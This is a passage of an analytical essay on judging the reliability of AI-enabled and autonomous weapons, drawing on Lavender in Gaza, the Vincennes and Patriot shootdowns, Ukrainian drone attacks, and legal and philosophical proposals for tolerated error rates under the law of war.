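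In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. In passages that Longreads (2024) quotes, one source says that officers often served as a "rubber stamp". They normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was male, even though they knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites The Guardian's report that the program identified 37,000 potential targets.

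If these accounts are right, the check could hardly have improved Lavender's precision. Suppose the program marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, including 10 women. An officer who checks only whether the target is male will remove the 10 women but approve the 90 wrongly marked men, so precision rises from 90 percent to about 91. Even when done perfectly, this check does not catch the main mistake, which is taking a man with a loose connection to a militant group for a fighter.

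The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the data is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a brief summary of press reports, says the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

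Humans could have made every decision and still added almost nothing to the software's accuracy. To find out, an investigator would need to know how often officers rejected Lavender's correct and incorrect marks, which are the *a* and *b* of the earlier calculation. The length of the review is only indirect evidence. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish in that time that a stranger belongs to an armed group.

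The pressure to review quickly may grow as armies use such software to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If much of the larger cell's work was routine, the army loses little by automating it, but some of its staff may also have noticed mistakes.

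### When a check does harm

A human check lowers precision if the reviewer is more likely to approve false alarms than real targets. This could happen when an enemy tries to deceive her. Suppose the software detects targets by their heat and flags 19 tanks under camouflage nets and 20 heated plywood decoys. The reviewer has only a daylight photograph, in which the decoys look like tanks and the nets look like bushes. If she approves 90 percent of the decoys and 30 percent of the tanks, precision falls from 49 percent to about 24 percent. Precision would be higher if she also had the thermal image, or if she did not review the targets at all.

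A check can also do harm by taking too long, even if the reviewer's judgement is excellent. A warship far from any air route might face 100 missiles over the course of a war and stop 98 of them if its interceptors fired automatically. If an officer had to approve each launch and was too late for one in ten, the interceptors would stop only about 88, and about 12 missiles would get through instead of 2. Her check would protect almost no civilian aircraft, because so few would be nearby. Near a busy airport, the same delay might be worth accepting, because one mistaken launch could kill hundreds of passengers.

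## What have accidents and combat use shown?

In 1988 an American warship shot down an airliner, and in 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Both weapons were highly automated but operated by crews, and investigators could at least partly separate the machines' faults from those of their users. There is much less evidence about the AI-guided drones that have killed people in Ukraine.

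### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a radar to computers, displays and missiles. Navy analysts recovered its data tapes, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew told the captain, William Rogers.

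| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | The aircraft was descending towards the ship |
| Transponder | Only Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | The aircraft had left its route and was moving into an attack position |

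Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian, although Kahn and colleagues suggest it did. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Military aircraft also used Mode III, so the code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. The crew believed their colleagues' spoken reports over the figures on their own screens, so they did not defer too much to the machine.

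The mistake about the transponder began when an operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. His equipment did not follow the aircraft and kept receiving signals from the place where he had first pointed it. Radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground when he announced a possible F-14.

Another sailor then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen must have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously fit the evidence to a story they already expect. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own screen. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. One officer did stand up and say the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his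 hand to acknowledge him.

The navy historian Samuel Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, instead attributes the reports of a descent to a reused track number. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474 and then changed it to 4131. When Rogers asked about 4474, the computer had already reassigned that number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. The crew therefore correctly told him that 4474 was descending, but the number no longer referred to the airliner.

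Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but the reuse of 4474 could still have caused confusion. His timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 about two minutes before the launch. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 383. If Cox is right, the reuse of track numbers was a weakness in the device, even though each figure it displayed was accurate.

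The setting made all these mistakes more likely. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airfield, Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

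Past experience was also a poor guide. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 contacts by radio, and only two of them were commercial aircraft. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area controlled from Oman. A crew that judged by past challenges would expect about one contact in 75 to be an airliner, but that rate depended more on which aircraft the ships had chosen to challenge than on which aircraft were flying.

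USS Sides, a nearby American ship with less advanced equipment, tracked the same airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged that the plane was not a threat. According to Cox, he assumed that Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his assessment. The comparison between the ships is imperfect because the airliner was not flying towards Sides.

Correct reports might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought its height was unlikely to have decided whether the ship fired, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on that report, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter. The chain of command cleared everyone on the ship, although Elish's idea of a "moral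 crumple zone" implies that the nearest operators would take the blame.

Aegis would rightly have passed a test of its radar alone. Engineers who also examined its controls might have noticed that the large screens could not show height and that the transponder equipment did not follow its target. Fogarty recommended that the navy look into changing both. The navy needed a realistic exercise to find out how a crew would handle these weaknesses under pressure. Fogarty suggested flying target drones as if they were airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated attackers.

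But the navy had already assessed this crew and given it the highest readiness rating. In an exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, the crew had to pick out attacking aircraft among normal air traffic. Fogarty lists no exercise that combined an approaching airliner with a gun battle at close range. The ship had also missed two planned exercises because it deployed early. So an embedded assessment can also pass an unreliable system if it leaves out the conditions that cause trouble.

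### Patriot in Iraq

The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot firing units in Iraq, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged this defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and eight of these engagements succeeded, as the ninth probably did. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

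The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to base on 22 March 2003. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. The crew queried the Tornado's transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. A statement to Parliament in Hansard (2004) lists several causes, including the failed transponder and the Patriot software's wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's crew had no warning of the transponder fault and that investigators suspected a loss of power.

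In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The board reports that one of the two aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the battery had first tracked the aircraft by mistake.

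The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". This would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine each object, but in Iraq the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 allied flights. Batteries also had poor links to other air-defence systems, so they could be "very much alone". The think tank CNAS (2017), which published army psychologist John Hawley's study of Patriot, describes the causes as "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

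There were so many friendly flights that even a very low error rate was dangerous. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but if we count the nine missiles and two aircraft as Patriot's targets, its precision was about 82 percent. These figures are rough, because many flights never came near a Patriot and the count of targets leaves out any mistaken launches that missed. To reach 99 percent precision against the same nine missiles, the batteries could have shot down only about one friendly aircraft in 450,000 flights. By the earlier formula for test sizes, an army would need about 1.35 million flights without a mistake to demonstrate that error rate with 95 percent confidence.

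Engineers could have found part of the problem by testing the device alone, running recordings of friendly aircraft through the software to see how many met the criteria for a missile. Whether the result was acceptable would still have depended on how many friendly aircraft were nearby, how often their transponders failed and whether the crew could ask anyone else about a suspicious track. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulations with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

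Some embedded tests had already exposed one of the faults. The electronic identification system performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly. More testing would not have helped unless someone acted on the results.

It also matters when crews first try a weapon. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how armed forces buy software, argues that accidents are more likely if operators can comment only during the final tests, when it is too late to fix a confusing interface by changing the basic design. If an army brings in a crew only after the device has passed its own tests, it may discover a bad display when it can do little except add a warning to the manual.

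### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Early accounts of an attack can be badly wrong. Crowe first said that Flight 655 was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's inquiry contradicted him on all three points. In Ukraine, the public account of one much-discussed drone attack rests mainly on a developer's statements, and the account of another rests mainly on wreckage.

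The first attack took place near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, but became public only in June 2026. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that Ukrainian forces had launched ten "Terminator" drones, which lost or gave up their communication link and then used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), a commentary calling for a treaty, quotes him as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." It dates the attack to about two years before it became public and reports at least two deaths.

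If this is true, people chose the area and time, and the drones chose whom to attack, which would make them autonomous weapons under the US definition. But Kokhanovskyy has an interest in making such drones sound effective, and we can learn little about their accuracy from the two reported deaths without knowing how many people the drones detected, how many drones missed, and whether any of the soldiers were wounded or surrendering.

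Taken literally, his words describe a weapon that attacks everyone it finds. Its software would identify every lawful target, but it would also flag everyone else, a false-positive rate of 100 percent. Its precision would equal the share of lawful targets among the people present, so distinguishing them from other people would be left entirely to whoever chose the area. Such a weapon would fail any isolated test of whether it can tell soldiers from civilians. It might pass an embedded assessment for a field that contained only fighting soldiers, but the result would no longer apply once one of them was wounded.

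### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators found more physical evidence about the Russian drone that killed three civilians at the Zaporizhzhia gas station in July 2026. Besides the Nvidia computer, they found cameras but apparently no antenna for communicating with an operator. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Ukrainian air-defence commanders therefore concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. This conclusion is less certain than the deaths or the presence of the computer. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, though an explosion can destroy parts, but it does not show what instructions the drone had received before launch.

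The accounts differ on that point. According to Help Net Security, the operators chose only the area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, and that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Both accounts could be true if the operators chose tanks as a category and the software chose a particular tank. But they suggest different faults. The software may have mistaken something else for its target, which would be a recognition failure, or it may have recognised the tanks correctly but hit a building on the way, which would be a navigation failure.

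An isolated test, such as flying the drone past buildings towards dummy tanks, might have detected either fault. But even a drone that passed every such test could have killed people here, because its operators had sent it to a gas station. A gas station is normally a civilian object, though one that supplies military vehicles may become a military objective. An embedded assessment would have to include the operators' decision to send the drone there, and an image of a propane tank can't show whether that decision was lawful. Judging the attack would require knowing what the operators believed about the station and the people sheltering there.

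### What a hit rate leaves out

Drones with automatic terminal guidance keep flying towards a target after the operator has selected it, even if jamming cuts the link in the last seconds. This can raise the hit rate, the share of drones that strike the selected target. A published hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. A manufacturer might leave out drones that lost their link before reaching the target area, while the unit that launched them might include them.

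A hit rate does not measure distinction, because it counts a strike on the wrong object as a success if the drone was aimed at that object. Suppose operators select 100 vehicles as military targets, but 10 are civilian, and they send one drone at each vehicle. With manual steering, 30 percent of the drones hit their targets, striking 27 military vehicles and 3 civilian ones. With automatic guidance, the rate rises to 70 percent, and the drones strike 63 military vehicles and 7 civilian ones. The number of civilian vehicles struck more than doubles along with the hit rate, while precision, the share of struck vehicles that are military, stays at 90 percent.

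Better guidance can still protect civilians if the army uses it to launch fewer drones. To hit the same 27 military vehicles, it would need about 43 drones instead of 100. Those drones would still hit about 3 civilian vehicles, but only 13 drones would miss and crash elsewhere, down from 70.

### One flaw in many weapons

Each of these cases involved a few weapons at most. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre is more concerned about a flaw shared by many identical autonomous weapons. He assumes that the weapons work well in most conditions and that armies can sometimes use them lawfully, so his argument also applies to weapons that have passed their tests.

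Scharre defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do after it begins to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and how long the correction takes. If a person must approve every attack, she may notice the fault and stop the weapon before it does more damage. A weapon that nobody can reach may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type that share the flaw may fail at the same time. Scharre lists hacking, deception by the enemy, software errors and surroundings the designers did not expect among the possible triggers.

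Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones on each mission, and each drone has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong object. If the failures are independent, about 10 drones will fail on each mission, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose that all the drones share a flaw that makes them attack the wrong objects only in a certain kind of weather, which occurs on one mission in 100. The average is still 10 failures per mission, but all 1,000 drones fail on that one mission and none fail on the other 99.

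An ordinary device test may not reveal this difference. If engineers fly one drone on many different days, they will find a failure rate of about 1 percent in either case. If they fly all 1,000 on a single clear day, none of the drones with the shared flaw will fail. An engineer who wrongly treated those flights as independent trials would conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. The flights of the ten drones at Bakhmut may not have been independent either, since the drones presumably used the same software over the same field.

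Scharre concludes that human-machine teams are preferable "whenever possible". He accepts that people also make mistakes and that automation may do better in normal conditions. But he argues that an autonomous weapon might fail less often and still do much more damage when it does fail. The Vincennes accident is consistent with this, since the crew made a terrible mistake but fired at only one aircraft.

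Patriot is a harder case for him because crews can share flaws too. The army had trained its operators to trust the same software, and the April shootdown followed the one in March despite human supervision. The software mistook the two aircraft for different kinds of missile, so correcting the criteria for anti-radiation missiles might not have prevented the second accident. Commanders still had time between the two accidents to change the procedure, which they might not have with a thousand drones in the air at once.

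An embedded assessment therefore has to cover how many weapons an army will launch together and how quickly anyone could stop them. Commanders could send a small group first and check the results before releasing the rest. They could also use several versions of the software, so that one flaw would be less likely to affect every weapon. Engineers would then have to test each version separately.

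## What should an autonomous weapon be compared with?

To judge from an error rate whether a weapon is good enough, someone must first decide what to compare it with. Suppose crews use an autonomous drone to attack military vehicles on a road, and 5 percent of their attacks hit civilians. With the invented figures below, the drone passes some comparisons and fails others.

| Comparison | Share of attacks that hit civilians | Does the drone pass at 5%? |
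|---|---|---|
| A weapon that makes no errors | 0% | No |
| A soldier who judges the vehicles by eye | 12% | Yes |
| Crews with the army's ordinary rockets | 10% | Yes |
| Crews with the best alternative, a remotely piloted drone | 3% | No, unless jamming rules out the alternative |
| A limit set in advance | 4% | No |

No army could meet a standard of zero errors with any weapon. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, by CNA, an American research organisation that studies military operations, draws on more than 2,000 incidents and concludes that such operations will always carry some risk to civilians. A government that demanded perfection only from autonomous weapons would in effect ban them, and its army might go on using rockets that hit civilians twice as often as the autonomous weapons would. People who object morally to letting a machine decide who dies might still accept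 that additional harm to civilians.

### Machines against soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It would feel no anger or fear, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which may have misled the crew of USS Vincennes. Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors, combine information faster and report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

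Much of Arkin's evidence comes from a 2006 US Surgeon General's report on American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked a non-combatant, and 17 percent agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. These answers concern misconduct and attitudes, not how often soldiers honestly mistake a farmer for a fighter, which is the kind of mistake targeting software would have to avoid. He acknowledged that nobody had yet developed software that could tell combatants from non-combatants better than people can.

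His point about self-protection does apply to honest mistakes. In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge. The post had been attacked every day of the previous week, and the soldiers took the people for fighters. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. According to the analyst Larry Lewis, writing for CNA (2018), the resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four. A robot would have had no life of its own to protect, so it could have waited for a clearer view. But if it had been guarding the soldiers, waiting would still have put them at risk.

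People also make such mistakes when they are in no danger. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator, a remotely piloted drone, watched vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three and a half hours. Analysts who saw the same video told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground never learned of this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. An autonomous weapon could have used the analysts' warning only if someone had sent it and the weapon's software could act on it.

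In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) reviewed the debate between Arkin and his critics. He thought that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but he found that the critics had not ruled out limited roles against particular kinds of target. He still supported a ban because he saw a strong enough case that such weapons are evil in themselves.

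### How often soldiers get it wrong

Lewis reports that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, say only that friendly fire caused "a significant fraction" of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War.

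These figures are shares of the harm, so they don't show how often soldiers make mistakes. If other causes had produced 900 American casualties in 2003 instead of 90, the friendly-fire share would have been about 2 percent, even with the same number of friendly-fire casualties. The sources also count different things. Lewis attributes half of the *casualties* in Afghanistan to misidentification, while Lawfare quotes experts who attribute half of the *incidents* to it. The Uruzgan attack would count 23 times in the first calculation and once in the second.

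Lewis and Ilachinski use a more helpful measure, the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the total number of strikes. This differs from the false-positive rate that engineers usually report for software. Suppose that 1,000 civilian cars and two car bombs approach a checkpoint, and a soldier fires on both car bombs and on two civilian cars. Half of his attacks hit civilians, but his false-positive rate, the share of civilian cars he fired on, is only 0.2 percent. Software with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would fire on ten civilian cars, five times as many as the soldier. A manufacturer could make the software look better than him by comparing its 1 percent with his 50 percent.

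Civilian harm also differs from error. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* distinguishes strikes where attackers expected civilian casualties and judged them not excessive from strikes where they misidentified the target or didn't know civilians were there. The first kind adds to the harm rate even though nobody misidentified anything. An army can also bomb an empty farmhouse by mistake without harming a civilian.

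Armies mostly count their own mistakes, and they may miss many of them. International forces in Afghanistan began to track civilian harm in 2008 to counter outside allegations, and Lewis and Ilachinski concede that the tracking was imperfect. *Mistakes in War (2024)* lists over-reliance on inadequate video among the problems with US investigations. If an army's strikes harm civilians 10 percent of the time but investigators find only half of these cases, its official rate will be 5 percent. An autonomous weapon that harmed civilians 5 percent of the time, and whose testers recorded every case, could then look no better than the soldiers even though it made half as many mistakes.

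The choice of missions can distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose that soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 1 percent of attacks in open country and 10 percent in towns, while autonomous weapons do so in 2 percent and 15 percent. The machines are worse in both places. But if soldiers carry out 80 percent of their attacks in towns and the machines only 10 percent of theirs, the overall rates are 8.2 percent for the soldiers and 3.3 percent for the machines.

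Even a fair measurement of soldiers' errors may soon be out of date. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its planning and its guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and tried harder to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year. Lewis found no sign that the changes made missions less effective or increased the force's own casualties. A machine that was slightly safer than soldiers in 2008 might therefore have been no safer than soldiers two years later.

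### Soldiers with different weapons

Soldiers fight with sensors, maps, weapons and other people's reports, so their unaided judgement is an odd standard for an autonomous weapon. Wood, who wants to judge weapons together with their users, would therefore compare humans who use autonomous weapons with humans who use conventional ones, rather than simply comparing machines with humans. Wood would ask how autonomous weapons affect soldiers' ability to carry out their missions successfully and responsibly.

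Lewis had earlier made a similar comparison between remotely piloted drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on world politics, quotes his finding that drone attacks were "ten times more likely to result in civilian casualties". The data covered mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to Chamberlain (2013). This finding is a reason not to assume that a more advanced weapon will harm fewer civilians. But commanders may have sent the drones on different missions, so the figure alone doesn't show what would have happened if crewed aircraft had carried out the same attacks. The blog post suggests that the way people used the drones mattered more than the drones' limited view.

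Wood's comparison also doesn't specify which conventional weapon to use. He mentions "dumb" weapons, and an autonomous drone may easily look good beside unguided shells. A fairer comparison is with the best alternative available for the mission, which might be a different weapon, a later attack or no attack. The law of war imposes a related duty to choose less harmful means.

In Wood's example of the command centre, the autonomous drone that mistakes mops for rifles kills fewer civilians than a guided bomb. But a soldier could steer the same drone by remote control and recognise the mops, or the attackers could wait until the cleaners go home. If jamming makes remote control impossible and the commanders will leave before the cleaners do, the autonomous drone may be the best option.

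Another alternative is to use the new software without letting it choose targets. Lewis and Ilachinski propose programs that alert soldiers when someone walks into the target area or when a red cross is visible on a building. If an autonomous drone harms fewer civilians than today's crews because it notices such things, the army should also find out how well the crews would do with the same alerts.

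However, an army can narrow its own alternatives. If it buys only autonomous drones, its commanders can truthfully say during a battle that they have nothing better. The comparison therefore has to start when the army is still choosing what to buy.

### A failure rate set in advance

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that governments should regulate autonomous weapons much as they regulate bridges and medicines. They call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". This level depends on what the system is worth, what greater reliability would cost, how much harm a failure would do and who would suffer it.

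A bridge's tolerance level might require it to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If the bridge collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge meets the standard and collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted resources.

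A single bad outcome doesn't show whether a medicine met the standard. Simpson and Müller imagine a rule that an antimalarial drug may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If one man hallucinates, regulators still need to know how many others took the drug and what happened to them. The same is true of a weapon with a tolerated failure rate, since one wrongful death may be within the limit or part of a pattern that exceeds it.

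Under their scheme, public authorities must set the reliability level and license weapons only after thorough testing, engineers must build weapons to that level, and commanders must use them only under the approved conditions. Anyone who fails to do so is blameworthy for the deaths that result. But if everyone meets these duties and the level allows, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants, nobody is blameworthy for the deaths within that limit. Someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a side effect.

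Investigators would need a way to find out who had failed. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) recommends following the aviation industry, where investigators of a mid-air collision look for mistakes throughout the life of the aircraft, since someone may have made the main one years before the flight. Conn and colleagues want developers to record each autonomous function and the people responsible for it at every stage.

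Simpson and Müller limit the tolerance levels that governments may choose. The weapons must expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. One objection is that the weapons protect one country's soldiers at the expense of the other country's civilians, who never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller answer with the example of a dam. The villagers below it face a new danger because the dam may burst, but they are still better off if they are less likely to drown than before. Similarly, civilians in a war benefit if their overall risk falls, even if the soldiers benefit more.

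Simpson and Müller's rule would limit how much weight governments could give to benefits for their own forces. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that weapons that reliably follow the law would spare soldiers psychological harm and moral guilt. Under the rule, an army could not impose extra risk on civilians to obtain these benefits.

Autonomous weapons could reduce total civilian deaths while still putting some civilians at greater risk. Suppose that 10,000 civilians live in a war zone, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of dying in a wrongful attack by human forces, which makes 20 expected deaths. Autonomous weapons that target pickup trucks with mounted guns lower the risk to 0.1 percent for most civilians but raise it to 5 percent for 100 plumbers who carry pipes on their trucks. Expected deaths fall to about 15, but each plumber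 is 25 times as likely to die.

Simpson and Müller's own principles imply that an average failure rate is not enough to judge an autonomous weapon. They accept that people who impose a risk must be able to justify it to each person affected. They also discuss a policy that cuts expected deaths from 40 to 11 by making one person in 20 five times more likely to die, and consider it objectionable unless something else justifies it. A regulator would therefore also have to check whether the weapon endangers some groups much more than others.

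### Fewer mistakes per attack, more attacks

Suppose crews with ordinary rockets make 100 attacks a month and hit civilians in 10 percent of them. The army then switches to autonomous drones, which hit civilians in 5 percent of attacks. Because the drones are cheap and put no pilots at risk, the army now makes 300 attacks a month.

| | Attacks | Share that hit civilians | Civilian incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
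| Rockets | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Autonomous drones | 300 | 5% | 15 |

Each attack is half as likely to hit civilians, but civilian incidents rise by half because the army carries out three times as many attacks. It could have doubled its attacks without causing more incidents.

The same can happen with weapons that are not autonomous. Conn and colleagues warn that software that helps people make decisions may significantly increase civilian deaths, even though humans remain in charge.

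Simpson and Müller's first condition depends on the number of attacks, because it concerns the risk that a force's operations pose to civilians. If 10,000 civilians live in the area and each incident kills one of them, a civilian's monthly risk of being killed rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, so the drones would fail the condition despite their lower error rate. But their example of one non-combatant for every 100 combatants doesn't limit the total number of civilians attacked, since an army that attacked ten times as many combatants could also attack ten times as many civilians.

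Whether the drones are to blame for the extra incidents depends on what the army would otherwise have done. If it would have made 300 attacks with rockets, causing 30 incidents, the drones prevented 15. The extra attacks might also shorten the war. Fifteen incidents a month for six months come to 90, fewer than the 120 from ten a month for a year. But commanders are likely to be optimistic about how soon they will win, and Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons may make governments too willing to go to war.

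### Limiting the rate, the total or both

An army can meet a limit on the share of its attacks that hit civilians without making anyone safer. If 10 of its 100 attacks hit civilians, it can add 100 attacks on depots with no civilians nearby, and the share will fall from 10 to 5 percent. A regulator can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each kind of mission. Even then, the number of attacks that hit civilians may grow as long as the army keeps attacking.

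A limit on the total has the opposite weakness, because it would treat an army that hits civilians in all ten of its attacks the same as one that hits civilians in ten of 100. It is also hard to choose one number that suits both a small raid and the defence of a country against invasion. If the limit were absolute, an enemy could make the defender reach it by placing civilians near its own forces.

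It therefore makes sense to use both the error rate and the total, but in different ways. A government could refuse to approve a weapon for a kind of mission if its error rate on those missions is too high, and treat a rising total as a reason to pause and investigate. The total should count people harmed as well as incidents, because otherwise an attack with 23 casualties would count the same as one that wounded a single person.

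The international force in Afghanistan monitored both measures for its ordinary weapons. In January 2011, CNA noticed that the rate of civilian harm was rising in several types of operation and alerted the headquarters, which changed how it operated. Lewis and Ilachinski report that both the rates and the numbers then fell. They caution that a rising rate does not necessarily mean a force has become careless, since the rate also depends on the surroundings, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians. An army can calculate the rate only if it also records the attacks that harm nobody.

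## Does the law of war set a reliability threshold?

The treaties on the law of war set no minimum hit rate or maximum false-positive rate for any weapon. Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. *Modern Weaponry and Warfare*, a study of how governments review new weapons, points out that neither the 1949 Conventions nor the 1977 Protocols prohibit any specific, easily identifiable weapon. Other treaties ban particular weapons, such as cluster bomblets, but lawyers must judge autonomous weapons mainly by general rules.

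The law of war applies at two levels. It determines whether a weapon is unlawful by nature, so that nobody may use it anywhere, and whether a particular attack with an otherwise permitted weapon would be lawful. Judging the weapon resembles an isolated assessment of the device, and judging the attack resembles an embedded assessment that includes its users and setting, though courts have not kept the two entirely separate.

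### Weapons that nobody may use

Critics of unreliable weapons rely on the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4) of the Protocol. The ban covers attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The usual example of uncontrollable effects is a contagious disease, because it spreads from soldiers to anyone they meet. A judgment collected by the Case Matrix Network, which gathers legal material on international crimes, quotes the article's description of such attacks as "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction".

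A weapon is unlawful by nature if every attack with it would be indiscriminate. Careful crews and well-chosen targets cannot make such a weapon lawful, so a lawyer applying this test can largely ignore who will use it. But the test is easy for a manufacturer to meet, since even a drone that often mistakes buses for troop carriers would pass if it could realistically be used where there are no buses.

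The outcome may also depend on what "directing" a weapon means. Suppose a drone attacks everyone it finds, as the developer of the drones used near Bakhmut seemed to claim they do. One lawyer might say a commander directs the drone at an enemy trench by releasing it over the trench. Another might say nobody can direct it at anything, because it would attack a medic in the trench as well as a rifleman.

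The Protocol limits how far a commander can rely on the choice of area. Under Article 51(5)(a), bombarding a town as a single target is indiscriminate if the town contains several clearly separate military objectives among civilians. If an enemy has a radio mast, a depot and a barracks in different parts of a town, an army may not bombard the whole town as a single objective. The rule refers to bombardment, but releasing the drone over the same town would be hard to defend.

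### Attacks that depend on the setting

Articles 48 and 52 require armies to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A weapon's software may therefore identify a bridge correctly without establishing that it is a lawful target, because the bridge may have lost its military importance the day before.

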